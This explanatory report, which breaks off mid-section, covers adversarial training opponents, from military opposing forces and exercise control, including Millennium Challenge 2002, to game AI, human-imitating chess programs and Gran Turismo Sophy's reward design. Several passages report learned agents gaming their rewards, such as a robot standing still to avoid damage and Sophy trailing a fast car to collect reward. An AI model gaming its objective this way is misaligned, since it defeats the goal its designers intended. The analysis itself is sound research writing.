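# Adversarial AI Opponents Built for Training: How They Are Made, What They Learn, How They Are Contained and How They Become Dual-Use

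## What is a training opponent for?

A training opponent is a person, unit or program that acts as the enemy so that someone else can practise. Armies assign soldiers to the role, air forces maintain squadrons for it, and video game studios write software characters to give players a good fight. Researchers have since added programs that learn to fight by trial and error, and language models that play a hostile commander or government. All of them are meant to help the people they serve by resisting them and sometimes beating them.

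A military unit with this task is called an opposing force, or OPFOR. *Simulated Enemy, Real Pressure* (Marquis, 2025) describes one at Hohenfels in Germany, where American soldiers in black fired blanks and threw gas grenades during an exercise of more than 7,000 people from 15 nations. "We're basically playing the bad guys for them," one of them said. Both sides wore sensor vests and had laser transmitters on their weapons, so a hit could register as a "kill" without a bullet. Another soldier remarked that anyone can go into the woods with blanks and come out pleased. The vests can show people that they are not as good as they thought.

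The air force equivalent is an aggressor squadron. The US Air Force activated its first, the 64th, in 1972, after heavy losses in air combat over Vietnam. The squadron now flies 30 F-16s from Nellis in Nevada. Western exercises colour the enemy red and the trainees blue, while Chinese exercises reverse the colours. In free play, the opposing force chooses its own actions within agreed limits and may win. Staff known as exercise control, or the white cell, set those limits, rule on outcomes and can stop play.

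### Three jobs that pull against each other

*64th Aggressor Squadron*, an official fact sheet from Nellis Air Force Base, summarizes the squadron's work as "Know, Teach, Replicate" and gives its mission as preparing pilots to win against any adversary. This work can require an opponent to copy a particular enemy, be hard to beat, and teach. An opponent that gets better at one of these often gets worse at another.

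Lieutenant Colonel Jan Stahl, an aggressor pilot for more than ten years, describes all three aims in The War Zone's *Inside The Air Force's Elite Aggressor Program*. To copy the pilot of a Chinese J-20 fighter, Stahl studies what sort of person China recruits for the aircraft, what that person flew before and which situations they train for. Stahl also wants local pilots to face a threat harder than anything they are likely to meet in battle. And the squadron looks for instructors who are able "to not just want to win all the time" but to teach the other side. These aims partly conflict, because an opponent harder than any real enemy is a less accurate copy of one. Part of the copy is invented anyway, since American pilots train with stealth fighters far more than anyone else does and Stahl's colleagues have to guess how a foreign pilot would respond to them.

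The US Army addresses part of this conflict with two series of manuals. According to the Army, one assesses the tactics of real adversaries, and the other covers how the opposing force should operate in exercises against US troops. The Army's *TTC Student Handbook* calls for a "non-cooperative, free-thinking" adversary whose tactics and equipment represent a mixture of forces that troops might encounter. This composite resembles any single country less closely, but the Army doesn't have to base its training on one guess about the next war.

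A chess program that is hard to beat can be a poor teacher. A novice who wants to practise spotting and exploiting blunders can lose fifty games to a program that never blunders without getting a chance to try. A writer for The Strong National Museum of Play, a fairly good player, dislikes playing computers largely because most programs make no obvious mistakes and can be beaten only with a strategy beyond most people's reach. Programmers therefore make chess software that sometimes picks a weaker move or errs deliberately. In *What You See Is Not What You Get*, Wetzel and Anderson argue to fellow game developers that paying customers want to have fun, whereas many developers assume the goal is to build the program that wins most.

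Fighter pilot training has a similar problem. Aptima, a developer, says in *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* that trainees learn badly if they lose every time, and that their skills may not advance if training is too easy. Its researchers had seven artificial pilots of uneven ability, and proposed keeping them all in a library and matching each to the trainee and the scenario. Stahl says the US Air Force already sorts the companies that supply aircraft to play the enemy into levels of capability, because a pilot on a first few flights in an F-16 needs a different opponent from an F-22 weapons officer.

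An opponent that learns to fight better can spoil a lesson, even if it follows doctrine. Petty (2003), in *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, imagines a trainer who wants trainees to practise defending against a hasty attack, one launched with little preparation. Over several sessions, the software enemy learns that hasty attacks are dangerous and ineffective, and switches to other tactics. It now fights better, but the trainees don't get the intended lesson. If it also abandons the doctrine of the army it represents, Petty warns, the result may be negative training, which teaches habits that fail or do harm in the real task.

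This is why a high win rate is poor evidence that a training opponent is any good. It measures one of the three jobs.

### What "human-like" can mean

Designers often say they want a human-like opponent. They can mean at least three different things by this, and a program can satisfy one while failing the others.

An opponent may share human limits. People see only what they look at, forget things, attend to only a few things at once and need time to react. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) explain in their survey, *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, that game programs usually lack these limits. Most receive the positions of objects directly from the game's data, so software players in the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* often collect items without looking at them. In strategy games that hide most of the map, developers typically give the program a few possible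 locations for the human's base, one of which is correct. Perfect aim and instant reactions also reveal that a player is a program. Removing these advantages is hard because a program without perfect aim is often too incompetent to pass for a person.

An opponent's limits matter to teaching as well as to realism. *CogniPlay*, a 2025 project at the Université Catholique de Louvain on human-like game players, notes that superhuman programs often rely on strategies that ignore the limits of human memory and thought. A trainee who loses to such a strategy cannot easily adopt it, whereas *CogniPlay* aims for play that people could reproduce.

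A program with a human reaction time does not necessarily make human mistakes. It can still choose the best available action every time, and a program that errs constantly may err in ways no person would, such as getting stuck on a corner of the scenery. Świechowski and Ślęzak add that people seldom keep repeating an error, and judges in *Unreal Tournament* contests quickly identified the software players that did. Deliberately weak moves at random intervals are therefore not very human mistakes. Microsoft's *A New Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes—on Purpose* describes a more promising approach, in which a chess program learns from the errors people make.

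Human aims are the hardest of the three to supply. Świechowski and Ślęzak watched a program play *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game in which a side wins by eliminating every enemy unit. The program had two soldiers left and the other side had one. One of the program's soldiers had the enemy in its line of fire, but its comrade stood in the way. It fired anyway, killing both and winning the game. The rules permit this, but people rarely do it because they typically avoid harming their own side. A trainee who practises against an enemy that disregards its own losses may learn to expect attacks that most real commanders would refuse to order.

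Designers must also decide which humans to copy. Players differ by age, skill and temperament, and an average over all of them may resemble nobody. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes steering a program away from behaviour that is clearly not human, since this is often easier to recognise. Petty made a similar distinction in 2003, using the label "Martian" for learned behaviour that no plausible human would show. Only some plausible human behaviour fits the doctrine of the force that the program represents, so an opponent can behave like a believable human and still be a bad copy of the enemy.

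### Four families of opponent

Human opposing forces are soldiers, pilots or staff officers who play the enemy. Scripted programs follow rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if fired upon, take cover". Learning agents develop tactics through practice or from records of how people fought. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, play commanders or states by reading a description of the situation and writing a decision.

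Software-run units in a military simulation are called computer-generated forces, whichever method controls them. They can be tanks, aircraft or infantry, and can fight on the trainee's side or the enemy's. Their main purpose in training is to reduce the number of people who must play roles, according to Løvlid, Luotsinen and colleagues (2017) in *Data-driven behavior modeling for computer generated forces*. The reduction can be large. Petty describes ModSAF, an older American system that ran a force of roughly battalion size on a single personal computer or workstation.

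Scripts long dominated this software. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) found no mention of machine learning on any of the leading packages' websites. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, explain that developers build scripts by drawing out the knowledge of experienced pilots, which takes a long time, and that the resulting enemies are often so predictable that instructors have to watch and steer them by hand. Van Oijen and Toubman point out, however, that a script suits a lesson that must run the same way for every trainee.

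Reinforcement learning replaces the handwritten rules with a score. A program called the agent acts in a simulation and receives a number, the reward, that rates how well it is doing. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, so that actions leading to more reward over time become more likely. Van Oijen and Toubman trained agents on two flying tasks, using the reward to specify the goal and leaving the algorithm to find out how to achieve it. For keeping formation, the reward depended on the agent's distance and bearing from the lead aircraft. For combat, it depended on factors such as who won, how long the fight took and how many missiles were left.

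The agent is guided only by that number. In one of Petty's early experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to explore hostile terrain, but it learned to avoid damage by standing still as much as the rules allowed. It survived for a long time and explored very little.

Self-play means training an agent against current and earlier copies of itself, so that its opponents improve as it does. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, combined self-play with gradually harder tasks to train simulated F-16s. Each aircraft learned separate policies for attacking, getting into position behind an enemy, and escaping, and a "commander" policy chose among them. In battles of ten against ten, agents with a commander won 80% of the time against enemies that picked among the same three policies with fixed probabilities. The team then linked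 the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, where people in a mock cockpit can fly with or against them. The 80% win rate shows that the agents fight well against other software, but not whether people learn from fighting them.

### Neither weapon nor tester

Unlike a weapon, which is meant to harm or disable a real enemy, a training opponent only simulates harm, and everyone can train again after a good session. It also differs from a tester, such as a security specialist whom a company hires to break into its own network. The tester reports flaws in a system, while the training opponent should leave people better prepared.

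However, these distinctions depend on purpose and setting, and very little on the technology. Van Oijen and Toubman's combat agent can play red to test existing tactics for weaknesses, or play blue to develop new tactics for use in war. The 10th Air Force reports that American space aggressors support both tests and training exercises, using GPS and satellite jamming equipment that they largely built themselves. The equipment they use to imitate the enemy works the same way outside an exercise.

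Ideas have also moved in the other direction, from autonomous combat to training. *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017) describes a contest to build "human-like" artificial pilots for people to train against, and argues that software that can control a fighter should also be able to evaluate and advise human pilots. Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed at autonomous air combat from the start, and van Oijen and Toubman list training as a possible further use of its techniques.

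Trainers want realistic simulators for their own reasons, but that realism also makes it easier to turn a training opponent into a deployed combat agent. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) treats simulation as the place to prepare agents for deployment, and notes that an agent keeps more of what it has learned when the simulator closely matches real aircraft, sensors and weapons.

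These opponents raise three concerns. They may acquire abilities nobody asked for. Their actions or effects may escape the exercise; containment refers to the technical and human measures for preventing this. Finally, something built for training may be used for fighting, attacking or planning, which is called dual use. For example, the Fury, an uncrewed jet, began as a practice opponent for fighter pilots and later joined the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, for uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed ones.

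## How free is a military opposing force?

For most of the past eighty years, the US Army has maintained an invented enemy for its soldiers to train against. The first, created in the late 1940s, was Aggressor, the army of a fictional country under the Circle Trigon Party. It had its own uniforms, insignia and organisation, and eventually spoke Esperanto. Soldiers who captured an Aggressor prisoner or document had to make sense of an unfamiliar army, as they would in a war. But the Army often gave the role to ordinary units for the length of a manoeuvre, so they had little time to get good at it.

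Full-time opponents solved that problem. The Air Force began using them in 1972, in its aggressor squadrons, and the Army followed in the early 1980s when it opened the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert. Visiting units there fight a resident regiment that knows the terrain and whose full-time job is to play the enemy. The U.S. Army now keeps professional opposing forces in California, Louisiana and Germany, and another at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, as part of its training programme for commanders and their staffs.

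Colonel Rosenberger, in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, attributes much of the resident regiment's success to preparation. After the regimental commander issues orders, the subordinate commanders get a ten-minute break and then explain back what they must do, when and where. The staff then rehearses each course of action over a map board. None of this depends on special rules for the opposing force, and a visiting brigade could do the same.

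### An enemy assembled from parts

Army Regulation 350-2 governs the U.S. Army's opposing force programme. Its early aim was to give units an uncooperative, competitive enemy that outnumbered them where possible. The regulation's title has changed from *Opposing Force (OPFOR) Program* (1983) to the current *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (2015). Trainers now build a setting around the enemy, with civilians, criminals, politics and news. The regulation puts the intelligence staff of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) in charge of both the enemy and the setting, according to TRADOC's *Red Diamond* (2016).

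The Army has also changed the enemy it trains against. *Simulating the Operational Environment for Battle Command and Staff Training*, a set of Army slides from about 2002, labels the enemy used from 1984 to 1993 "monolithic". This was in effect the Soviet army. From 1993 to 2001 the Army used a "capabilities-based" enemy, which TRADOC documented in a series of six pamphlets. After that it used an "asymmetric" one, which looks for ways around American strengths.

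Today's composite enemy, the subject of the TC 7-100 manuals, serves a country called simply the State. The State wants more influence in its region and builds its forces mainly to fight its neighbours. It also plans how to adapt if a war with them draws in an outside power such as the United States. It has a president, a national command authority and six armed services. In wartime, its peacetime headquarters hand their units over to new fighting commands. The manuals are written from the enemy's point of view, so "friendly" means the opposing force.

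Much of the detail is deliberately loose. The State "may" have a weapon or "might" be developing one, so scenario writers can choose between the latest missiles and obsolete ones. The tactics are also a starting point, and US units cannot assume the enemy must follow the manual.

The US Army uses a composite opponent because it has not found a real force with the equipment, organisation and tactics to test every task a US brigade might have to perform. Analysts reviewed states and armed groups around the world and combined their best practices. Troops preparing for a particular opponent can use the Army's other series, planned as four manuals on North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The Army announced the Russian volume in *New Army Techniques Publication informs force on Russian tactics*.

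A composite gives the opposing commander more freedom, because nobody can object that the Russians would never use a particular tactic. But the composite becomes outdated. TRADOC scheduled an update of the main tactics manual for fiscal year 2017. In 2020, when many of the manuals were nearly ten years old, it was planning an update for fiscal year 2021.

### How an exercise limits its enemy

In *Want Better Training Outcomes?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie (2026) recommend that an opposing commander's brief set a result to pursue and supply resources, information and constraints. The commander then chooses a plausible plan and should be able to explain how it serves the assigned purpose. A brief that listed actions to perform against the trainees would leave the commander little room for judgement. The enemy's resources also have to be scarce,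 because if it can replace every loss, the trainees learn that their successes do not matter.

Staff exercises, in which a headquarters practises without troops in the field, can use a story for the same purpose. The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise* recommends that the white cell work like an opposing command post and that all its members know the storyline, main events and training objectives, so that they can improvise while still serving the purpose of the exercise.

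The National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025) sets limits for both sides, including rules on artillery and desert tortoises. In division-level exercises, written instructions limit the amount and type of artillery the opposing force may use against live troops. Another rule caps the damage this artillery can do to a battalion in one phase. The opposing force may not capture, search or switch off the visiting unit's equipment for intercepting signals. An observer decides what an attack on that equipment would have achieved.

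Exercises also need to limit what information reaches the trainees. At the National Training Center, observers who coach the visiting trainees meet observers attached to the opposing force at least a day before a fight in a town to go through the opposing force's plan, including its main weapons, booby traps and reserves. This makes the fight safer, but it also gives the coaches information that the trainees should have to find out for themselves. Controllers also see both sides' airspace plans, while the trainees receive a version that shows only their own.

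During the fight, lasers and sensors decide most exchanges of fire, and observers rule on the rest. If a sniper rifle has no laser transmitter, the sniper points out the target to an observer, a comrade fires a blank, and a second observer near the target decides the result. A soldier who wants to silently kill a sleeping enemy must bring an observer, who wakes the victim and tells them they have been killed. The soldier may not touch the victim. When a column drives into a minefield and the system counts too many vehicles as destroyed, the senior observer may let that result stand for the leading vehicles and return those behind to the fight.

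Controllers sometimes choose an outcome to suit the exercise instead of judging what would have happened. In division exercises, they can fix the result of a simulated artillery or air strike in advance if the scenario or the training objectives require it. If the trainees' special forces attack a senior enemy headquarters without first arranging it with exercise control, the controllers restore that headquarters to its earlier strength so that everyone else who is training still has enough of an enemy to fight.

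Safety rules override all of this. Vehicles may not manoeuvre within 50 metres of enemy soldiers on foot. If a crew meets an enemy too close to fire at safely, the driver stops, the vehicle commander crosses both arms over the face, and the gunner turns the weapon at least 90 degrees away before firing a blank. A soldier on foot aims at the ground, fires and calls out "safety kill". Observers can halt a foot patrol that has run short of water. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie want one designated person to settle disputes about play, but would let safety interventions take effect immediately and unconditionally.

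The after-action review comes last. Participants go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what was right or wrong about it, and what to do differently next time. They can listen to recordings of their radio traffic and watch a replay of the battle. Once the opposing force has secured its people, weapons and equipment, its leaders' first duty is to take part and explain how the fight looked from their side. The Army considers the method important enough for a separate manual, which it announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

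An opposing commander under these rules has wide freedom over tactics and much less over resources. Exercise control decides how long the enemy lasts.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known quarrel over these limits arose in the summer of 2002, when US Joint Forces Command, responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, staged Millennium Challenge. The exercise combined a computer war game with live manoeuvres, involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the forces of a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. Joint Forces Command had advertised free play, in which Red could win.

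According to Micah Zenko's 2015 account, which is based partly on interviews, the event began when Blue, the American side, sent Red an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. Blue expected to destroy Red's communications network and then listen to whatever Red used instead. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft without radio. When the American fleet entered the Gulf, Red fired enough missiles from land, ships and aircraft to overwhelm its defences. Small boats also attacked, some on suicide missions. The attack lasted minutes, and the simulation recorded 19 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

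Exercise control refloated the fleet, resumed the game and tightened the limits on Red. By Van Riper's account, controllers ordered Red to switch on air defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and to reveal where some of its units were. They also told Red not to use certain weapons or shoot down the aircraft bringing in American airborne troops and marines. When Van Riper discovered that his subordinates were getting orders that overrode his, he stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. He later complained that a free contest had become a scripted one with a predetermined outcome.

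General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the restart. Live units had come from across the country for a limited time, and a landing by force was one of the operations they were there to practise. If the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people would have had little to do and the command would have lost the remaining experiments. Officials also stressed that their aim was to test concepts and that which side won was secondary.

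This is a good defence of refloating the ships, but a weaker one of the orders that followed. If the defenders have orders to let transport aircraft through, a landing can still test whether the troops, radios and timetables work together, but not whether the aircraft would survive. The command's own report on the experiment acknowledged that controllers had constrained Red's free play to the point where the end state was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

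Van Riper's first attack is also better evidence that Blue failed to prepare for a first strike, or for an enemy who stayed off the radio, than it is for the figure of 19 ships. Only that figure depends on how the simulation modelled missiles and ship defences.

Trainers elsewhere in the Army had similar complaints. *Simulating the Operational Environment for Battle Command and Staff Training*, a set of slides from about the same time, lists exercise directors' constraints among the rules that needed to change. Some of these constraints ruled out free play or denied the opposing force an "even chance to win", which the slides attribute to guidance from the Army's chief of staff.

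### When should the opposing force win?

More than twenty years later, Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie begin with much the same situation on a smaller scale. An opposing force finds a weakness in the trainees' plan. Exploiting it would stop the trainees from reaching the next scheduled activity, so the director tells the opposing commander to hold back. The director has good reasons, since training areas are booked and several headquarters expect to meet their objectives. But the trainees never learn what their mistake would have led to, and anyone who later assesses their performance is judging a success against a restrained enemy.

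Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie conclude that the opposing force needs a genuine chance of winning within limits agreed beforehand. They accept that some enemy successes are illegitimate, such as those gained by exploiting a flaw in the simulation software or by knowing the training area in a way that no real invader could. A controller may reject such an action after explaining which agreed condition it breaks. If the controller cannot name one, the action should stand, even if it embarrasses the trainees.

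By this test, Van Riper's couriers and small boats look like valid surprises, because a real Gulf state could use both. A missile salvo that succeeded only because of a modelling error would not be valid. The controllers' orders to expose the radars and spare the transports also fail the test, because Red had broken no condition by defending itself and the controllers were protecting the schedule.

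The test is harder to apply to a resident opposing force. Rosenberger's regiment rehearses well, which is a fair advantage, but it also fights over the same desert month after month. That familiarity may be fair if the regiment plays a defender, since a real defender might know its own country just as well, but not if it plays an invader. Trainers therefore need to settle the regiment's role before the fight.

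Enemy deception, such as a false report or a dummy position, is useful if trainees can question it, compare it with other evidence and decide how far to trust it. When a controller who can see everything simply announces a reversal, trainees practise coping with surprise but learn little about judging evidence. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie suggest that planners agree in advance on what the enemy may fake and how controllers will rule on the effects. Trainees need not know which deceptions the enemy has chosen.

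If a legitimate enemy success makes the rest of the exercise impossible, the director may still stop and reset it, but should first preserve the evidence of how the attempt failed. This would have solved most of Kernan's problem, because Joint Forces Command could have refloated the fleet, kept the sinking as a separate result and labelled the landing a rehearsal.

The National Training Center's rules only partly fit this advice. One of its procedures for division exercises returns both sides to full strength at the start of each phase, except for trainees' broken-down equipment. That gives every unit a battle to fight, but it cancels much of what either side gained in the previous phase. Under other procedures, losses still have some effect. A division that wants a "dead" soldier replaced has to submit paperwork and wait at least eight hours before the replacement can start moving forward.

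Free play doesn't suit every trainee. A novice staff may need a scripted encounter and an instructor's help before it attempts the same task against active opposition. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie see value in both, if the exercise report makes clear where the staff had help and what it managed alone. This seems right to me only if readers see that distinction, and a commander who reads just the summary may miss it.

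Ryan (2026), in *We Need to Do Better*, describes an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026 in which a US armoured brigade made several assaults against a smaller team of Ukrainian drone operators, who destroyed it as a fighting force. The Ukrainians came from a unit with experience of the real war, so they knew how such an enemy would behave. Ryan takes the result as a sign that Western armies are learning too slowly from Ukraine. How far it would carry over to a battle depends on the limits agreed for the exercise, such as what jamming and air support the Americans could use, but the brigade did get to face the problem in training.

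### China's move away from the script

The Chinese air force moved to free play after a long tradition of heavily scripted training. *The PLA Air Force's Four Key Training Brands*, a study by Allen and Allen for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, traces this change through Golden Helmet, an annual air combat contest that began in 2011. The contest usually takes place at a base in the Gobi Desert and attracts a hundred or more pilots. They fight each other for individual and unit awards, so each pilot faces an opponent who is also trying to win.

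The air force removed restrictions a few at a time. The first contest introduced "free air combat" and dropped a rule about separating aircraft by height during horizontal manoeuvres. In 2014, headquarters picked the pilots at random instead of letting units choose, so half of them were newcomers. Different types of aircraft fought each other from 2015. In 2016, the organisers made one side the attacker and the other the defender, and pilots began to concentrate on completing a mission rather than shooting down the opponent. The 2017 contest added fights between groups of four aircraft. Chinese sources describe the process as an end to "nanny-style" preparation.

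Pilots had previously needed permission to alter an approved tactic, and some used the new freedom well. After a heavy defeat, Ji Chao, an officer in a southern air brigade, compared flying an advanced aircraft without the right skills and tactics to driving a race car on a road with a speed limit. Ji devised new tactics for the 2016 contest, changed them during a fight, and won 22 to 0 and 32 to 0.

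Free combat can still reward narrow preparation. In August 2014, two naval pilots who had trained for five months beat Golden Helmet winners in two-minute bouts. Allen and Allen suspect that the pilots had trained specifically for the test, a habit the air force shares. The organisers have tried to discourage this by judging what each engagement achieved as well as who won.

Most of this evidence comes from Chinese official media, which have reasons to report progress, but their reports also show how much control remained in 2017. Pilots apparently could not yet manoeuvre entirely at will, and Allen and Allen found no sign that aircraft and surface-to-air missile units practised fighting in the same airspace at the same time. A successful new manoeuvre normally goes to an operational unit or a test base for review before the air force writes it into regulations, and it can take a year or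 more to reach other pilots.

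## How do game developers build human-like opponents?

A commercial game opponent has to be fun to fight, so designers spend much of their effort limiting it. They make enemies miss shots, react late or arrive in manageable numbers. Game AI Pro, a handbook for developers, has a chapter on balancing difficulty by adjusting how accurately enemies shoot. Poor aim gives the player more time without making the enemy's tactics simpler.

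An opponent can also be too weak to enjoy. In GamesBeat's *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7*, Michael Spranger of Sony AI, Sony's research company, says that the computer drivers in the Gran Turismo racing games had always covered a narrow, intermediate range of ability, which left strong players with no computer opponents at their level.

### State machines and behaviour trees

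Orkin (2006), in *Three States and a Plan*, guessed that an audience of game developers would name the finite state machine as one of the two most common AI techniques in games. A finite state machine keeps a character in one state at a time, such as patrolling, attacking or fleeing, and the programmer writes the conditions for moving between them. For example, a patrolling guard attacks when the player comes into view and flees when badly hurt.

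Such rules are easy to follow when there are few. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on games and digital fiction, a single state machine for everything a character does becomes very hard to manage because any change may have unexpected results. Behaviour trees reduce this problem by arranging the rules as branches in order of priority. The program might check "escape the grenade" before "attack", and "attack" before "patrol". A designer can then add a branch without rewriting the links between all the others.

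*Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 game in which four Survivors cooperate to escape crowds of zombies, uses a layered state machine. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* describes characters whose behaviour consists of small actions nested inside larger ones. An action can continue, finish, switch to another action, or pause while something more urgent happens. If a zombie injures a character, the program first checks whether the innermost action has a response. If not, it checks any paused actions and then the larger action that contains the innermost one.

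Each switch comes with a written reason, such as "The player I was chasing died", which a learned policy does not provide. The log of these reasons helps programmers find faults, and an instructor could use the same kind of log after a training fight to explain what the enemy was doing.

### Planning in F.E.A.R.

Before the 2005 shooter *F.E.A.R.*, Jeff Orkin worked on *No One Lives Forever 2*, in which each character had several goals that competed for control, each with its own small state machine. In a designer diary on GameSpot, Orkin says the weakness of this approach was that the character ran through a fixed sequence of steps once a goal became active.

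Orkin (2003), in *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games*, proposed that characters should work out how to reach their goals, which would make them less repetitive and predictable. The programmer lists the actions a character can take, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. Suppose a soldier with an empty gun has the goal of killing the player. Shooting requires a loaded weapon, and reloading provides one, so the program plans to reload and then shoot. If the soldier first has to enter a room and the player is blocking the door, the program can look for another way in, such as a window.

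*F.E.A.R.* finds its plans with A*, an algorithm that games normally use to find a path across a map. A* can search for a sequence of actions in much the same way. Because the planner makes most of the choices, Orkin needed only three states in the state machine.

GDC Vault's *Three States and a Plan* describes a game designed to make combat as exciting as a match against a team of skilled people. Some enemy soldiers fire to keep the player down while others advance. They also split into search parties and use grenades to force the player out of hiding. They shout orders to each other, which makes them seem more human but also warns the player of what is coming.

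A planner can combine actions in an order that nobody scripted, but only actions that the designers gave it. The evidence for how human the soldiers seem is weak because it comes mainly from the people who made and promoted the game.

### Pacing the pressure in Left 4 Dead

Players memorise enemies that always appear in the same places. Booth found that several hand-made sets of positions did not solve this, because players learned them all and prepared for each in turn. *Left 4 Dead* therefore uses a program called the AI Director to choose where and when most enemies appear.

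The Director keeps a number for each Survivor that stands for "emotional intensity". The number rises when zombies injure the player or when a zombie dies nearby. It falls with time, unless zombies are still attacking. The Director uses the highest of the four numbers to run a repeating cycle:

- **Build-up:** it sends the full range of threats until the number passes a threshold.
- **Peak:** it keeps up the pressure for another three to five seconds.
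- **Fade:** it holds back most new threats and waits for the current fight to die down.
- **Rest:** it keeps threats low for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has travelled far enough.

In *Left 4 Dead* on normal difficulty, a mob of 20 to 30 zombies attacks at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds, except during lulls. The most powerful enemies appear regardless of this cycle of attacks and lulls. Three-quarters of mobs come from behind, because the team is usually fighting other enemies in front. According to GamesRadar's *The Making Of... Left 4 Dead*, the game never has more than 30 zombies at once. It removes and replaces them out of sight, so players feel they face thousands.

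Booth modelled this rhythm on *Counter-Strike*, a team shooter in which quiet tension alternates with sudden combat. Mejerwall's *Growing an AI Director into a Full Adventure Director* describes how a later team extended Booth's design to the whole combat experience of a cooperative action game.

The Director works more like the staff who run a training exercise than like an opposing commander. It eases off when the team is in trouble, which is when a real enemy would press harder. This suits entertainment, and perhaps a beginner's first lessons, but trainees who practised only against such an enemy might come to expect a rest after every hard fight. The intensity number is also a guess based on injuries and nearby deaths, so a bored expert who kills zombies at close range will register as excited.

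*Left 4 Dead* similarly restrains the programs that fill in for missing human teammates. Booth gave them imperfect knowledge and simulated aiming and reaction times so that players would accept them as fair. They also cheat in the players' favour. Their bullets cannot hurt teammates, they never throw petrol bombs, and one that falls far behind teleports back to the team when no human is looking.

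### Copying human chess players

Developers with enough records of human play can train a program to imitate it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a version of the chess program AlphaZero trained on human games. AlphaZero looks for the move most likely to win, whereas Maia predicts the move that a person of a given strength would make. The paper also introduced a network that predicts when a person is about to make a large mistake.

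The usual test is move-matching, the share of positions in which the program's top prediction is the move the person played. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports a score of over 50% for Maia, in chess positions that offer more than 30 moves on average. It also tested for known human biases by comparing Maia's suggestions with those of Leela, a much stronger program. Maia showed most of the biases tested, but it was no more reluctant than Leela to move a piece backwards, although people tend to prefer advancing.

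A program can predict weak players' moves well and still be too strong for them. The chess program Maia-1100 learned from players rated around 1100, but *ChessArena* (2025) gives its rating on real chess platforms as about 1600. This is probably because Maia picks the most popular move. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so few individual blunders are popular enough to be chosen.

The original Maia needed a separate network for each rating band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with one model that accounts for both players' strength. It predicted moves better at most levels of move quality, with an average score of 53.25%. *Otter* (2026) reached 55.23% by also using the game's earlier moves and information about time. Given only the current position, Otter scored 47.61%.

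Otter's lead over Maia-2 is a rough estimate because its developers took Maia-2's score from the earlier publication. The comparison between the two versions of Otter is more informative, and suggests that a person's next move depends heavily on how the position arose and how much time the player has, as well as on the position itself.

Other successors changed how the program represents the game. *Chessformer* (2026) explains that ALLIE treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. Maia-3, which uses the Chessformer design, is the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, according to *Matilda* (2026). For the board game Go, a version of KataGo imitates human players of a chosen strength and historical era.

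Imitating a particular person is harder. An early method adapted Maia to individual players and matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their moves than the ordinary Maia, but it needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. Maia4All needs only about 20 games because it starts from what it has learned about other players. Even so, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes imitating individual historical champions as an open problem.

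Military trainers who want to copy this approach will be short of data. Maia-2 learned from 169 million chess games, all played under the same rules and with every move recorded, and no army has comparable data on enemy commanders.

### Teaching a racing program manners

A racing opponent has to be fast without ramming people off the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI tried to teach Gran Turismo Sophy to be both fast and clean. Ten times a second, Sophy chose how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. Its reward was a weighted sum of eight terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

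| Term | What it rewarded or punished |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, with nothing for progress made off course |
| Off course | Time off course, multiplied by the square of the car's speed |
| Wall contact | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the car's speed |
| Tyre slip | Tyres sliding in a different direction from where they pointed |
| Passing | Metres gained on nearby cars, with an equal penalty for metres lost |
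| Any collision | A fixed penalty for contact, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | Hitting a car in front, with a penalty that rose with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed penalty for contact that was probably Sophy's fault |

The team changed these terms for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of its three tracks. It used the unsporting-collision penalty only there, left out the tyre-slip penalty, and made the off-course penalty rise with speed rather than with speed squared.

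When Sophy was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast car and collect its reward without risking a crash. Adding a reward for passing gave it a reason to overtake. Sophy lost that reward when another car passed it, so it also had a reason to defend its place and could not accumulate reward by passing the same car repeatedly.

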